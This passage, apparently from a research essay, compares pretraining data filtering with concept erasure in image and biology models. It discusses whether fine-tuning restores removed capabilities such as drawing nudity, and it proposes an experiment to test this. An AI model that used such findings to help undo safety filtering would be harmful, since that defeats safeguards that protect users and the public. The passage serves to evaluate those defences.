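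Visual concepts fall in between. A model has to learn them from examples, but it may already have most of the parts it needs, and suitable examples are usually easy to find. By this reasoning, filtering would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning an open-weight image model to produce nudity.

Filtering may still protect image models against accidental recovery better than erasure does. A model that has never seen nudity should not start drawing it after training on photographs of dogs, just as the biology models learned nothing about the missing subject from Wikipedia. But Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models only on the missing concept, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned only erased models on dog photographs. A direct test would be to fine-tune a filtered image model and an erased one on the same harmless pictures.
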